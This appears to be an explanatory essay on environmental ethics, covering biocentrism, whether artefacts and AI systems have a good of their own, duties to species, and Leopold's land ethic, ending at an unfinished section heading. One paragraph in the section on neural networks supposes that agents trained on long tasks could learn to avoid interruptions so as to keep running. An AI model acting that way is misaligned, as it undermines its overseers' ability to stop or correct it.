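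*Duties and Priority Principles of Taylor's Biocentric Egalitarian Individualism*, a set of teaching notes, raises the question of whether a theory about individual organisms can make sense of restitution. The town can plant new orchids, but it can't compensate the ones it killed. At most it can benefit other orchids, and it's unclear how that would make up for the harm to those particular plants.

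### Whether anyone could live by it

Taylor held that every organism has the same inherent worth. The critic Gene Spitler objected that this would make shooting a neighbour no worse than swatting a fly. Taylor replied in *In Defense of Biocentrism* (1983). According to Emmerman-Mazner, he accepted that killing a wildflower is as wrong as killing a human if all else is equal. But he said that all else is often not equal, and that people may kill a flower or a fly when they have an adequate moral reason. He thought that trampling a wildflower out of dislike for the landowner would be a greater wrong than killing a person in self-defence.

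The principle of self-defence seems to allow a patient to kill dangerous bacteria with antibiotics. It doesn't openly favour humans, since people may also defend themselves against human attackers, including blameless ones. But a course of antibiotics also kills vast numbers of harmless gut bacteria. If bacteria have the same worth as people, it is hard to see why a patient may do this when nobody may kill a crowd of bystanders to stop a single attacker. A more selective drug would kill fewer harmless bacteria but would rarely spare them all.

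Eating raises a similar difficulty. Taylor couldn't defend vegetarianism by saying that plants matter less than animals, so he appealed to distributive justice. Growing crops for people takes much less land than growing them for livestock, so a vegetarian diet leaves more of the Earth for wild organisms. This is a good argument for eating less meat, but it doesn't explain why one person may kill thousands of plants in a lifetime to stay alive, when nobody may kill even one innocent person to survive. Taylor also limited his theory to wild organisms and left crops and farm animals largely aside. As Emmerman-Mazner notes, this makes his account of eating hard to assess, because most food comes from farms.

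The philosopher Bryan Norton applied the same comparison to Taylor's principle of minimum wrong. If building a museum would take away what some homeless people need to survive, the city couldn't justify it by showing that every other site was worse or by helping other homeless people later. Yet Taylor's principle allows a town to destroy wild plants on those terms. To restore consistency, James Sterba proposed new principles that never allow one species' nonbasic interests to override another's basic ones. These would protect the meadow from the golfers, but they would also stop a town from clearing wild land for a library or a concert hall.

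So Taylor's view probably can't be both livable and egalitarian. His priority principles are sensible rules for people who think wild organisms matter a good deal and humans matter more, but they don't fit the claim that all of them matter equally.

### Giving some lives more weight

Many biocentrists have therefore dropped the claim of equality. VanDeVeer, in *Interspecific Justice and Intrinsic Value*, points out that biocentrism doesn't require it. All organisms might have worth but in very different amounts, just as all people have a shape but not the same one. Taylor had argued that all species must have the same worth because nobody has shown any to be superior, but failing to prove a difference doesn't prove equality. VanDeVeer thinks differences in worth are more plausible because organisms are so varied, ranging from microbes to people.

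His own "stepped" version holds that being alive, being sentient and having rational autonomy each add value to a life. A small insect's worth may be close to zero, so people needn't agonise over every step. He allows that rarity can also add to a creature's total value, and he would take far more care over a *Nanaloricus mysticus* than an ordinary roach. That animal is about a hundredth of an inch long and so unusual that zoologists gave it its own phylum. Lombardi (1983), in *Inherent Worth, Respect, and Rights*, also grades worth by capacities, and concludes that it is reasonable to restrict rights to human beings.

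The British philosopher Robin Attfield based a graded form of biocentrism on consequentialism, the theory that people should bring about the best overall results. He held that an organism's good lies in developing the capacities essential to its kind. Plants can grow and reproduce, most animals can also move, perceive and feel, and humans can reason and direct their own lives. He gave more complex capacities precedence over simpler ones, but only when both are at stake. Humans get no automatic priority, so a person's trivial wish doesn't necessarily outweigh a tree's need to live.

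Gary Varner, an American philosopher, based interests on desires and on biological functions. In his view, an oak has interests because natural selection shaped its parts to perform certain functions. He ranked such interests below desires, and desires below the long-term projects around which people organise their lives. He thought that the death of a creature with desires is generally worse than the death of one without them. Nicholas Agar, a philosopher from New Zealand, started from the value of preferences and extended it to simpler organisms, whose goals he thought resemble preferences to a lesser degree. He also argued that recognising the value of so many lives reduces conflict, because their ends depend on one another.

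| View | A bacterium | An oak | A dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | Equal in worth to a person, though people may kill it in self-defence | Equal in worth to a person | If wild, equal in worth to the oak; it can suffer as well as die, but this doesn't raise its worth |
| Attfield | Some value, from growth and reproduction | Some value, from growth and reproduction | More, because perception and feeling take precedence in a conflict |
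| VanDeVeer | Worth close to zero | Little worth of its own, though rarity or usefulness can add value | Much more, because it is sentient |
| Varner | Interests of the lowest rank | Interests of the lowest rank | Higher-ranking interests, because it has desires |
| Agar | Very little, because its goals are only faintly like preferences | Little, for the same reason | Much more, because it has real preferences |

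Grading solves the problem of the fly and the neighbour but creates another, because many tiny values can add up to a large one. Tens of trillions of bacteria live in a human gut. If each counted for one-trillionth of a person, a drug that killed ten trillion of them would do as much harm as killing ten people. A defender of grading could give a bacterium an even smaller value, but would need a reason for the figure beyond the fact that it gives the desired answer. The alternative is to say that no number of simple lives can outweigh a more complex one. Antibiotics would then be permissible, but so would clearing any number of oaks to save one dog, and plants would affect a decision only when nothing more complex was at stake.

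Alan Carter raised a related objection to Attfield in *Inegalitarian Biocentric Consequentialism, the Minimax Implication and Multidimensional Value Theory* (2005). Attfield wanted to maximise value, gave precedence to human capacities and counted the good of people who might exist as well as those who do or will. He also thought it better to develop many people's capacities to some degree than a few people's fully. Carter argued that these claims together favour creating as many people as possible, each with capacities developed only to the lowest acceptable level, even at the expense of other species. He called this the Minimax Implication. Attfield answered that overpopulation would damage the ecosystems that make life worth living, and would take habitat from future animals and plants whose lives also have value. Carter conceded that people need working ecosystems, but thought the theory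 could still permit the extinction of species they can do without. Tiehm's buckwheat may well be one such species. The problem arises partly from counting merely possible people, which a graded biocentrist needn't do. But human capacities would still take precedence, which would leave the buckwheat with little protection in any close contest.

### Whether grading brings sentience back

How much an organism counts in these graded theories depends mostly on sentience, or something close to it. That is why a dog counts for more than an oak and, in VanDeVeer's version, part of why an insect may count for almost nothing. A sentientist may reasonably ask what simply being alive adds to an organism's moral standing.

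Graded biocentrism gives a reason to protect living things in cases where sentientists have none. A graded biocentrist can regret the death of each buckwheat plant even if nobody notices the extinction, and has a reason to choose the haul road that spares the plants when both routes cost the same. If that road is longer and costs much more, a very small moral weight on the plants won't justify building it.

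Evidence for a weight that small is hard to find. Reactions to the dandelion behind the shed don't help, because intuition can't distinguish no wrong from one too slight to notice. VanDeVeer appeals to common convictions, for example that a child's life is worth more than a rabbit's, and a gorilla's more than a mouse's. But sentientists share those convictions and can explain them by differences in mental life. These cases therefore support grading, but not giving weight to organisms that feel nothing. A graded biocentrist still needs an argument for that, such as Taylor's that a being with a good of its own deserves some respect even if nothing matters to it.

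## Whether machines and other artefacts would count too

If an organism can have moral standing without feeling anything, a machine might too. A thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature, and corroded wiring is bad for it in roughly the way root rot is bad for a buckwheat plant. Whatever gives a plant a good of its own seems to give one to cars and corkscrews too, and perhaps to AI systems that have no experiences. Yet few biocentrists think we owe thermostats anything. Philosophers call this the *problem of scope*, and many regard it as the most serious objection to biocentrism.

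How serious the problem is depends on what gives a plant a good of its own. Taylor said that a plant's parts work together towards goals, but a goal without a mind can sound like a metaphor. Many biocentrists have borrowed a theory from the philosophy of biology to show that plants literally have goals.

### What a heart is for

Pumping blood is the heart's function, and the thumping noise it makes is a side effect. The *etiological account of function* explains this difference by the heart's causal history (its etiology). Animals whose hearts pumped well survived and left descendants with similar hearts, while the thumping made no difference. Hearts therefore exist today because they pump, and a heart that thumps without pumping is defective.

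The philosopher Larry Wright introduced the account in 1973. His definition, which McShane (2019) discusses in *Against etiological function accounts of interests*, has two conditions. The function of X is Z if:

1. X is there because it does Z, and
2. Z is a result of X's being there.

This let biocentrists talk about a plant's purposes without assuming that it had a mind or a designer. They could also answer Feinberg's gardening example by saying that a bush has flowers because flowers led to seeds in its wild ancestors, whatever the gardener wants.

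Wright meant his definition to cover designed things too. The second hand of a watch is there because it makes seconds easier to read. A designer rather than natural selection put it there, but it still meets both conditions, as does the spiral of a corkscrew.

### From wildflowers to corkscrews

In 2013 the philosophers John Basl and Ronald Sandler argued that artefacts do have a good of their own. They began with plants:

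1. A plant's parts exist because of what similar parts did for its ancestors.
2. If a thing's parts exist because of what such parts do, the thing is goal-directed.
3. Anything goal-directed has a good of its own, which consists in whatever helps it reach its goals.
4. So plants have a good of their own.

A version of the first premise holds for almost any artefact. A wheelbarrow has two handles because somebody chose them for lifting and pushing. The second and third premises aren't limited to living things, so they lead to the same conclusion about the wheelbarrow.

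Basl and Sandler looked for a difference that would block this result and found none. Insisting that only living things qualify just restates the view in dispute. Responding to threats is not unique to living things, since a computer can speed up its fan to avoid overheating. The most popular suggestion is that a machine's goals belong to the people who make and use it. According to Moosavi's *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests*, they reply that a broken leg is bad for a sheep even though farmers breed sheep for human use, and that a child's ambitions are the child's own even if parents shaped them.

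Basl (2014), in *Machines as Moral Patients We Shouldn't Care About (Yet)*, argued that if plants have interests based on their goals, so do machines without minds, but that people can ignore these interests in practice. He imagined biologists growing a million trees and then destroying them to learn about the origins of plant life. He thought this would be permissible, and concluded that human interests must take priority over any number of such interests. But the case shows only that knowledge can outweigh the trees' interests, and as Goodpaster pointed out, something can count morally even when other interests outweigh it. Basl admitted that he had little to say to anyone who thought the experiment wrong.

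Basl's book *The Death of the Ethic of Life* (2019) argues against biocentrism by comparing plants with artefacts. Dunnington's review presents the argument as a dilemma. Either plants have no welfare, in which case the usual argument for their moral standing fails, or they have a welfare because of how selection shaped them, in which case corkscrews and computers have one too. If welfare is enough for moral standing, people then have duties to corkscrews. Basl thinks nobody will accept this, so he concludes that welfare isn't enough and that plants have no moral standing.

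Basl supports this with a version of the last man story in which the last woman on Earth decides whether to destroy her remaining machines. He thinks she has no duty to spare them. Moosavi finds that plausible, but points out that the machines may have no interests. If so, we can't draw conclusions from the story about plants, which may have interests that do matter. Basl's case against biocentrism therefore depends heavily on his claim that plants and machines have a good in the same sense.

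### Natural selection and design

Gary Varner tried to separate living things from artefacts by saying that only natural selection gives a thing interests of this kind. But it is hard to explain why the source of a purpose should matter. Dunnington notes that, oddly, plants would have no purposes at all on this view if God had designed them for certain purposes. Natural selection also isn't limited to living things. The philosopher Mark Bedau argued that the simple crystals that form clay can meet the conditions for it, because they replicate and some kinds spread more than others, yet hardly anyone thinks that a clay crystal can be better or worse off.

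Some environmental philosophers think natural origins matter morally for their own sake. Preston, in *Synthetic Biology*, finds this view in the work of Aldo Leopold and Holmes Rolston. A natural origin may be a reason to value a wild plant more than a designed one, but lacking it doesn't make drought any less bad for the designed plant.

McShane raises a problem for the etiological account itself. She imagines a plant that evolved in a warm, moist climate, where pores that release a lot of water keep it cool. If the climate turns cool and dry, the pores will still do what natural selection favoured them for, but they may kill the plant. So an organism's good can't just consist in its parts doing what they evolved to do. Basl could answer that the plant's real end is to survive and reproduce, and that losing water was only a means to that end. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the plant's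 good depend less on the history of its parts and more on what keeps it alive now.

### Organisms that make themselves

The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called the process that keeps an organism alive *autopoiesis*, from the Greek for "self-production". A living cell takes in food, turns it into the proteins and membranes it is made of, and expels the waste. If the process stops, the cell dies. A thermostat doesn't build or replace its own parts.

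On a related theory of function, the heart's purpose is to pump blood because pumping feeds the whole body, including the heart's own cells, and so keeps the heart going. *Biological Interests, Normative Functions, and Synthetic Biology* (Holm, 2012) based interests on this kind of organisation. This approach excludes thermostats from having interests, and has the advantage that an organism designed in a laboratory can have them without a history of natural selection.

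But self-production may not be unique to life. García-Valdecasas (2021), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, argues that autocatalysis, in which a chemical reaction's products speed up the reaction, also fits the definition of autopoiesis. A flame also keeps itself going while it has fuel. Supporters of the approach therefore add requirements, such as having distinct parts that each help to maintain the whole. Moosavi describes a counterexample from the philosopher Justin Garson, panic disorder. Panic attacks make people watch their bodies anxiously, which helps to bring on more attacks. They also make people avoid the places where attacks happened, so they never learn that those places are safe. Each part of the disorder helps to sustain it, but doctors regard it as a malfunction.

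Moosavi thinks that no purely causal description can show that something is good for a plant. A stick floating down a stream may catch on a rock and create a backwash that holds it there. The stick meets both of Wright's conditions but doesn't benefit from being stuck. In her view, calling something a function assumes that somebody or something benefits. A heart's pumping benefits the animal. A car carries passengers, makes noise and pollutes the air, but only carrying passengers is its function, because that is what people want from it. If humans vanished, a car's engine would no longer have a function, but a tree's roots still would.

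This is the most convincing way to distinguish plants from cars, and it also explains why breeding sheep for wool doesn't make the whole animal a tool, since the legs and heart still serve the sheep. Moosavi acknowledges that many philosophers of biology reject theories that build value into the idea of a function, and that her argument can't establish independently which things have interests. A sentientist can accept everything she says about cars and still deny that a tree benefits from anything.

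### Synthetic bacteria, xenobots and neural networks

These tests give different results for things that are neither ordinary organisms nor ordinary tools.

| | Did natural selection shape it? | Does it produce and maintain itself? | Whom or what does its working benefit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wild buckwheat | Yes | Yes | Itself, if plants can benefit at all |
| Bacterium designed from scratch | No | Yes | Itself in the same sense, and perhaps its makers |
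| Xenobot | Its cells, but not its overall design | Partly | Unclear |
| Thermostat | No | No | People |
| Language model | No, though training selects among its responses | No | People |

By 2010 biologists had rebuilt the genome of a *Mycoplasma* bacterium and used it to run a host cell. They copied that genome from nature, so its genes had an ordinary evolutionary history. A bacterium designed entirely by people would be a harder case for Varner. On his view, it would have no good of its own, although acid would destroy it as surely as a natural one. Its descendants would have a good of their own after many generations of natural selection. It is hard to believe that they could be harmed in a way that their ancestor could not. A test based on self-production would treat them all alike, which is more sensible.

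Xenobots are tiny constructs made from the stem cells of African clawed frog embryos. A computer tests many body designs, and researchers build the ones that perform a task best. Xenobots can move through water and heal after damage, and researchers reported in 2021 that a later version could replicate itself. Gellers and Hoły-Łuczaj argue in *Consider the Xenobot* that xenobots meet many of the standards that environmental philosophers set for moral standing, and that stopping one from moving or replicating requires a justification.

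A biocentrist can accept that each living frog cell has a good of its own. The whole xenobot is a harder case, because a computer designed its body for a task that people chose. Its ability to heal is some evidence that the whole has a good beyond that task, since a construct that repairs itself is maintaining something. But Gellers and Hoły-Łuczaj rest much of their case on the fact that xenobots are physical things that people can damage or destroy. That reasoning would also give moral standing to a corkscrew, so it won't help a biocentrist who wants to exclude artefacts.

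The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen applies the idea of autopoiesis to AI in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026). He argues that language models, the systems behind chatbots, have no drive of their own. They take their goals from users' requests, produce outputs for others and don't produce their own components. If the power failed, a model would stop, whereas a plant short of water grows deeper roots. Heylighen is writing about AI's motives and feelings rather than biocentrism, but his distinction would let a biocentrist give moral standing to a dandelion and deny it to a chatbot.

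The etiological account suggests the opposite. Heylighen himself describes training as a kind of selection, in which successful responses become more likely and unsuccessful ones die out. A trained network has some connections because they helped it predict text or please the people rating its answers. By Wright's definition those connections have functions, and by Basl and Sandler's argument the network has a good of its own. Scrambling the network would then be bad for it, whether or not it felt anything. This good would be strange, since it would consist largely in giving answers that people want.

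Heylighen also holds that nothing in AI training would produce a desire for power. That is less certain for agents trained on long tasks. An agent that avoids interruptions may finish more tasks, so training could reinforce habits that keep it running. These habits would make the agent a little more like an organism, but they would still serve the tasks people set, and the agent would still depend on people to build and power its hardware.

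### The options left to biocentrists

A biocentrist who already ranks bacteria far below people could accept that artefacts count too and rank corkscrews lower still. But this would affect real decisions. At Rhyolite Ridge, the autonomous haul trucks, like the buckwheats, would have a good of their own, and a longer road would wear the trucks out sooner. The mine's planners would have to weigh harm to the trucks against harm to the flowers, apart from the cost of repairs. Most people who want to protect wildflowers would see this as a reason to doubt the theory.

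Another response is to give up the claim that having a good of one's own is enough for moral standing. This would mean abandoning biocentrism as Taylor understood it, though some reasons to protect plants could remain. Dunnington suggests that plants' standing might rest on something other than welfare, or that a religious believer might base it on purposes God gave to living things. Someone could also hold that plants have intrinsic value even though nobody can wrong them.

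Biocentrists who want to exclude artefacts need a relevant difference between artefacts and living things, and the best candidate combines self-production with Moosavi's point about who benefits. This difference fits most people's judgments about thermostats, today's language models and designed bacteria. But it excludes machines only while they depend on people and serve them. Suppose engineers send solar-powered robots to the Moon, where they mine ore, repair themselves and build new robots. Then humanity dies out, and the robots carry on for a thousand years without feeling anything or doing anyone any good. A biocentrist who relies on this difference would have to say that a visitor who smashed one of the robots for fun had wronged it.

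## Whether a species matters apart from its members

If a road crew had to destroy either ten common daisies or the last ten plants of a rare species, most people would want it to spare the rare plants. But each rare plant would lose exactly what each daisy would, so a theory that gives moral standing only to individual organisms, as Taylor's does, has trouble explaining this preference.

An individualist can say that the rare plant is more useful, since insects may depend on it and chemists may one day want it, but not every rare species is more useful than a common one. The American philosopher Holmes Rolston gives the example of the tidal shore beggar's-tick in his encyclopedia article *Duties to Endangered Species* (1995). This increasingly endangered plant looks much like its weedy relatives, and he doubts that losing it would affect people or ecosystems.

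An individualist can also appeal to the plants that would have descended from the last ten. But a plant that never exists isn't deprived of anything, and if daisies spread over the empty ground, as many plants will grow there as before.

Holists have a more direct explanation, which is that the world loses a species as well as ten plants. Gunn (1980) concluded in *Why Should We Care about Rare Species?* that only an ethic that gives intrinsic value to species and ecological wholes can explain why exterminating them is wrong. Whether anyone can also wrong a species depends partly on what a species is.

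### Classes and lineages

On one view, a species is a class of organisms that people group together because they are alike. Darwin called the term "species" "arbitrarily given for the sake of convenience". Nothing can harm a class. If every red car rusted away, their owners would be worse off, but the class of red cars would just be empty. Taxonomists could also create or abolish species by redrawing the boundaries. Ornithologists once decided that the endangered Mexican duck was a type of mallard, and it came off the endangered list although the birds themselves had not changed.

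Many philosophers of biology, following Michael Ghiselin and David Hull, think instead that a species is a lineage, a chain of populations linked by descent. A lineage begins when it splits off from another, changes over time and eventually ends. On this view, a species is a particular historical thing, and organisms are parts of it, much as cells are parts of a body. Like a mountain, it can be a particular thing even if its boundaries are blurred.

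A lineage can dwindle, lose genetic variety and die out, so events can damage it. But quarrying damages a mountain too, and few people think this is bad *for* the mountain. Anyone who argues that we have duties to species therefore needs to show that a lineage has a good of its own.

### Rolston's argument

Rolston first set out his case in a paper that was also called *Duties to Endangered Species* (1985). It has roughly five steps:

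1. A species is a living lineage, which exists whether or not anyone classifies it.
2. This lineage has a good of its own, which can differ from the good of its members.
3. Organisms carry the lineage for a few years and pass it on, so the lineage matters more than any of them.
4. Extinction ends the lineage and everything it might have become.
5. So people have a duty not to cause extinctions unless they have a strong enough reason.

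Rolston called extinction "superkilling" because it destroys a form of life as well as individual lives. When a rhododendron dies, another replaces it, unless it was the last one.

*Rolston, Duties to Endangered Species (1985)*, a set of course notes on the paper, lists his examples for the second step. A forest fire kills individual aspens, but without fires other trees would displace the species. Some genes slightly weaken most of the organisms that carry them, yet give the species the variety it needs to adapt. The philosopher Lawrence Johnson gave an opposite example, in which a trait that helps each male to breed may shrink the population. Male argus pheasants evolved huge wing feathers that attract mates but make it harder to escape predators.

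Donhauser (2019), in *Endangered Species and Intrinsic Value*, thinks Johnson is making a category mistake. According to Donhauser, the feathers help each male in one way and hurt him in another, and talk of the species' interests is shorthand for what happens to the birds. This reply works well for the pheasants but is less convincing for the aspens, because the fire harms all the living trees and benefits ones that haven't sprouted yet.

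Even if a lineage has interests, it may not have moral standing. Sandler and Crane (2006), in *On the Moral Considerability of Homo sapiens and Other Species*, accept that species are individuals but point out that Styrofoam cups and pretzels are too. They argue that species hold together much more loosely than organisms do and have no fixed character to maintain, since a species often has to change to survive. In their view, a species has at most an interest in lasting a long time, being numerous and staying adaptable, and they ask why anyone should care about those interests. If being a living lineage were enough for standing, the gut bacterium *E. coli* would have the same standing as humanity.

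Rolston's view that people have no duty to save a species that is dying out naturally raises another difficulty. He reasoned that evolution normally replaces such a species, and he compared natural extinction to death by natural causes and human-caused extinction to murder. But it would be wrong to let a child drown just because the flood was natural. If a species had standing as a child does, people would presumably have at least some duty to rescue it too. Rolston's rule makes more sense if he valued the evolutionary process that produces species rather than the species themselves, and he did say that this process was what people ought to preserve.

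He also appealed to what conservationists do, such as when they killed hundreds of rabbits on an island to protect a plant that botanists had thought extinct. As the course notes observe, such cases show that officials assume species count, not that they are right. Animal Ethics' *Why we should give moral consideration to individuals rather than species* calls it arbitrary to value a species more because it has fewer members. The organisation objects to the killing of ruddy ducks and their hybrids to preserve the white-headed duck, saying that the two species play the same role in their ecosystem and so the ducks died for the sake of biodiversity alone. A sentientist will see these killings as a reason to reject duties to species. A holist could reply that such duties exist but are too weak to justify killing so many animals.

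### Russow's sceptical answer

Lilly-Marlene Russow, in *Why Do Species Matter?* (1981), tested the idea of duties to species against awkward cases, and the course slides *4a Species* list them. The Appaloosa, a spotted horse, is a breed and not a species, yet many people would be sorry to lose it, which suggests that being a species isn't what matters. Ornithologists had merged the Baltimore oriole and Bullock's oriole into a single species, but it is hard to believe that this made the Baltimore oriole's disappearance any less serious. Few people, however, would feel any duty to save malarial mosquitoes.

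Russow concluded that usefulness, stewardship and intrinsic value all fail to explain a general duty to species. She based her own explanation on the beauty of individual animals. People who admire a tiger are admiring that tiger, with its stripes and its way of moving, and not the abstract entity *Panthera tigris*. They want more animals like it to exist in future. Rarity matters because people prize an encounter with an animal more when they seldom see one. On this account, people have a reason to protect tigers but no duty to the species.

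Russow's answer fits the Appaloosa and the mosquito well, but it gives hardly any reason to save ugly or hidden species such as the humpback chub, an endangered fish of the Colorado River. Donhauser describes the chub as unimpressive at best, with no noticeable role in its ecosystem and less value to anglers than the bass and trout that now share the river. Beauty also seems too weak a reason for much of what conservationists do. *What is the value of a species?*, a forum post that tries out a similar view, asks how the look of some plants could justify killing deer to protect them.

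Others think Russow described beauty too narrowly. *Appreciating the Forest from the Trees* (Blog of the APA, 2023) argues that people can admire a tiger for its part in the life of its species, such as courting a mate or raising cubs. The fewer tigers there are, the larger the part each one plays. This makes the species itself something to appreciate, though still not something that people can wrong.

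### Sandler's middle position

In *The Ethics of Species* (2012), Ronald Sandler also denied that species have moral standing, but thought that people could rightly value them for their own sake. His *Conclusion* (2012) to the book supports an argument along these lines:

1. Something has inherent worth only if it has interests.
2. A species has no interests beyond those of its members.
3. So species have no inherent worth, although every living organism does.
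4. A long evolutionary history doesn't give a species value independently of anyone who values it.
5. So if a species has value beyond its usefulness, the reason is that people value it for what it is.

Sandler thinks a species can matter even if nobody happens to like it, although the fifth step may seem to imply otherwise. In UVA Law's *Free Range Podcast Ron Sandler* (2022), the host asked him to compare killing 1,000 common pigeons with killing the last 1,000 birds of a species just like pigeons in intelligence and habits. Sandler thought the second would be worse because we would lose a distinctive form of life, a unique piece of natural history, and everything that might have evolved from the species. He compared species to works of art. People who know when and how an artist made a painting, and what was new about it, have reasons to value it beyond its looks. Similarly, someone who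 understands what a species is ought to value it for what it is.

Sandler speaks more favourably of species in the interview than in the book, where he wrote that most individual species don't have considerable value of this kind. The two may be compatible, since the fact that people *should* value the humpback chub doesn't mean that many do.

Sandler's position explains the road crew's choice without assuming that a lineage has interests. It also gives people a reason to regret the loss of Tiehm's buckwheat even if no botanist still cares about it. But Sandler doubts that species would have any value in a world without people. Rolston would call that human arrogance. To show that Sandler is mistaken, he would need to explain how a lineage that feels nothing could be valuable with nobody to value it, and he mostly assumes that it could.

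### A species that exists only as seeds

Suppose the last wild buckwheat dies, but a freezer holds 5,000 healthy seeds. If a species is a class, it still has members, because a dormant seed contains a living plant embryo, and if it is a lineage, it has paused but not ended. Seeds can stay alive for a long time. In 2005, researchers in Israel grew a date palm from a seed about 2,000 years old.

Rolston would say that the freezer saves much less than it seems to. He argued that zoos and botanical gardens only "lock up a collection of individuals", cut off from the natural selection that shaped them, and that people can truly preserve a species only where it lives. This applies even more to a seed bank, where nothing grows or breeds. On Sandler's account, the seeds keep the species' natural history and its chance of future evolution, but no plant is living the buckwheat's form of life. The beauty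 that matters on Russow's account would also be missing until somebody planted the seeds.

All of them can agree that keeping a species as frozen seeds is better than extinction and worse than a living population. They would disagree about whether to accept a mining company's offer of a seed bank in exchange for the ridge. Someone who thinks of species as classes might accept it, but Rolston would not.

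### Wiping out a mosquito on purpose

An organism normally passes a given copy of a gene to about half its offspring. A *gene drive* is a genetic element that copies itself so that nearly all offspring inherit it, which lets it spread through a population even if it does harm. In 2018, researchers at Imperial College London reported a drive that disrupts a gene called *doublesex* in *Anopheles gambiae*, a mosquito that carries malaria. Females with two copies of the altered gene can't bite or lay eggs. Caged populations given the drive died out within 11 generations.

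Malaria kills around 600,000 people a year, most of them young African children, so on nearly every view the extinction of this mosquito would be permissible if nothing else worked. Rolston explicitly allowed exceptions to his duty to species for pests and disease organisms. But the case separates harm to a species from harm to organisms unusually well. The drive makes females infertile and need not shorten any mosquito's life by much, so a biocentric individualist has little to object to. For a holist, the drive destroys the species itself, which has existed for far longer than any mosquito lives.

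This difference could affect which method scientists choose. Some are working on drives that would leave the mosquitoes alive but unable to pass on malaria. If both methods were equally safe and effective, a holist would have a reason to prefer the one that spares the mosquito. But that method might still wipe out the malaria parasite, which is also a species. Anyone who feels no regret about losing the parasite should doubt that every species matters for its own sake.

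### The "dire wolves"

Dire wolves died out some 12,000 to 13,000 years ago. In April 2025, the American company Colossal Biosciences announced that it had brought them back as three white pups. National Geographic's *What a New Litter of 'Dire Wolves' Reveals* (2026) reports that two more, Baer and Ghost, followed in 2026. The Straits Times' *US biotech firm announces birth of two more dire wolves* (2026) calls them the "first species resurrected after extinction" in its headline, while National Geographic describes them as animals engineered to resemble dire wolves.

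To make the first three pups, Colossal compared DNA from ancient dire wolf bones with that of grey wolves, made 20 edits to 14 genes in grey wolf cells and cloned the edited cells. The edits affect traits such as size and coat. The two species' genomes differ in millions of places, and Angela Perri and colleagues estimated in 2021 that their lineages split about 5.7 million years ago. Canid specialists at the International Union for Conservation of Nature concluded in 2025 that the pups were neither dire wolves nor suitable stand-ins for them. Colossal's chief scientist, Beth Shapiro, has herself described them as grey wolves with 20 edits. In *Is Colossal's Dire Wolf Really a Dire Wolf?*, the company defends the name by appealing to "functional de-extinction".

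If a species is a lineage, the pups are grey wolves, because they descend from grey wolves, whose ancestors split from those of dire wolves millions of years ago. If a species is a class, whether the pups are dire wolves depends on which similarities count. A pale coat and a large body might be enough for a class based on appearance, but 20 edits are far too few for a class based on the genome.

Animals made from a complete copy of a dire wolf's genome would be a harder case. Someone who thinks of species as classes could say that the species had returned and its extinction had been temporary. On the lineage view, the chain of parents and offspring broke thousands of years ago, and these animals would start a new one. Sandler's reasons for valuing species would apply only in part, since a wolf on a guarded reserve doesn't live as dire wolves did among other Ice Age animals. So the hope of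 bringing a species back later does little to justify letting it die out now.

### Three daisies or a tree

Conservationists can't save everything, so they need to decide whether every species counts the same. In 1992, the biologist Daniel Faith proposed a measure called *phylogenetic diversity*. It adds up the lengths of the branches that connect a group of species to the root of their evolutionary tree, counting each shared branch once.

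Imagine four threatened plants whose last common ancestor lived 100 million years ago. One is a tree and the other three are daisies. The daisies shared a single lineage for 98 million years, then split into three species 2 million years ago. There is enough money for only one of two plans.

| | Plan A: save the three daisies | Plan B: save the tree and one daisy |
|---|---|---|
| Number of species | 3 | 2 |
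| Branch lengths, in millions of years | 98 + 2 + 2 + 2 | 100 + 98 + 2 |
| Phylogenetic diversity | 104 million years | 200 million years |

Plan A is better if each species counts equally, but Plan B is much better on phylogenetic diversity, because each extra daisy adds only 2 million years. Phylogenetic diversity also depends less on taxonomists' decisions. If botanists split one of the daisies that only Plan A saves into two species that diverged 100,000 years ago, Plan A would gain a whole species but only 100,000 years of diversity.

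Which measure is better depends on why species matter. If people can wrong a species as they can wrong a person, Plan A spares more victims, and having close relatives doesn't weaken a victim's claim to help. If species matter for the natural history they carry, Plan B is better, because the three daisies share most of that history. Rolston's comparison of extinction with murder favours Plan A, but he also remarked that two species from different orders may represent more biodiversity than two from the same genus. Sandler's interest in natural history favours Plan B, although he also values distinctive forms of life, which branch lengths don't measure. If one daisy grows on bare cliffs, another in bogs and the third in deep shade, he would have a reason to save all three.

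## Ecosystems as wholes in the land ethic and deep ecology

An ecosystem consists of the organisms in a place and the soil, water and air they depend on. It is a looser kind of whole than a species, whose members are related by descent. Most ecocentrists trace their concern for such wholes to Aldo Leopold, an American forester and wildlife manager. His book *A Sand County Almanac* was published in 1949, the year after his death, and its last essay is probably the most widely cited work in environmental philosophy.

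### Leopold's land ethic

Leopold (1949), in *The Land Ethic*, began with Odysseus, who came home from Troy and hanged a dozen slave girls he suspected of misbehaving. His contemporaries saw nothing wrong in this, because the girls were his property. Leopold thought that ethics had since grown to cover more relationships, first between individuals and then between individuals and society. He wanted to extend it to soils, waters, plants and animals, which together he called "the land". In his view, land was still property, as the slave girls had been, and owning it brought privileges but no obligations.

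Aldo Leopold argued that people accept ethical limits because they belong to communities whose members depend on one another, and that the land is such a community. He pictured it as a pyramid with soil at the bottom, followed by plants, the insects that feed on them, the birds and rodents that eat the insects, and large carnivores at the top. People share a middle layer with bears, raccoons and squirrels. Energy from the sun flows up through the layers as animals eat, and death and decay return nutrients to the soil. Each species is a link in many food chains, so removing one can have unforeseen effects.

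Leopold also had a practical reason for wanting a new ethic. In 1933 farmers in southwestern Wisconsin could get free labour, machinery and materials if they adopted measures against soil erosion for five years. Many accepted, but afterwards they kept up only the measures that were quickly profitable. A 1937 state law let counties write their own land-use rules, but a decade later none had. Leopold concluded that self-interest would never protect enough. He doubted that more than 5 percent of Wisconsin's 22,000 native species of higher plants and animals had any economic use.

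Aldo Leopold asked people to judge land use by what is ethically and aesthetically right as well as by what pays. He held that an act is right if it "tends to preserve the integrity, stability, and beauty of the biotic community", and wrong if it tends otherwise.

The weakest step in this case is from dependence to duty. The philosopher Luke Roelofs argues that natural wholes such as the biosphere aren't communities in the everyday sense of a group joined by mutual benefit and concern. Biologists use the word for any set of populations that live in the same place and interact. A tick and a deer belong to the same community in this sense, but the tick doesn't benefit the deer and neither cares about the other.

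Roberta Millstein, a philosopher of biology who reinterprets Leopold in *The Land Is Our Community* (2024), thinks interdependence is enough to create duties. If people accept duties to one another because they are interdependent, she argues, consistency requires them to accept duties to the land as well. But people also recognise duties to those they don't depend on, such as a castaway on a remote island, so interdependence can't be the whole basis of ethics among humans. People's dependence on healthy soil also gives them a self-interested reason to look after it, which an anthropocentrist can accept.

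### A deer cull

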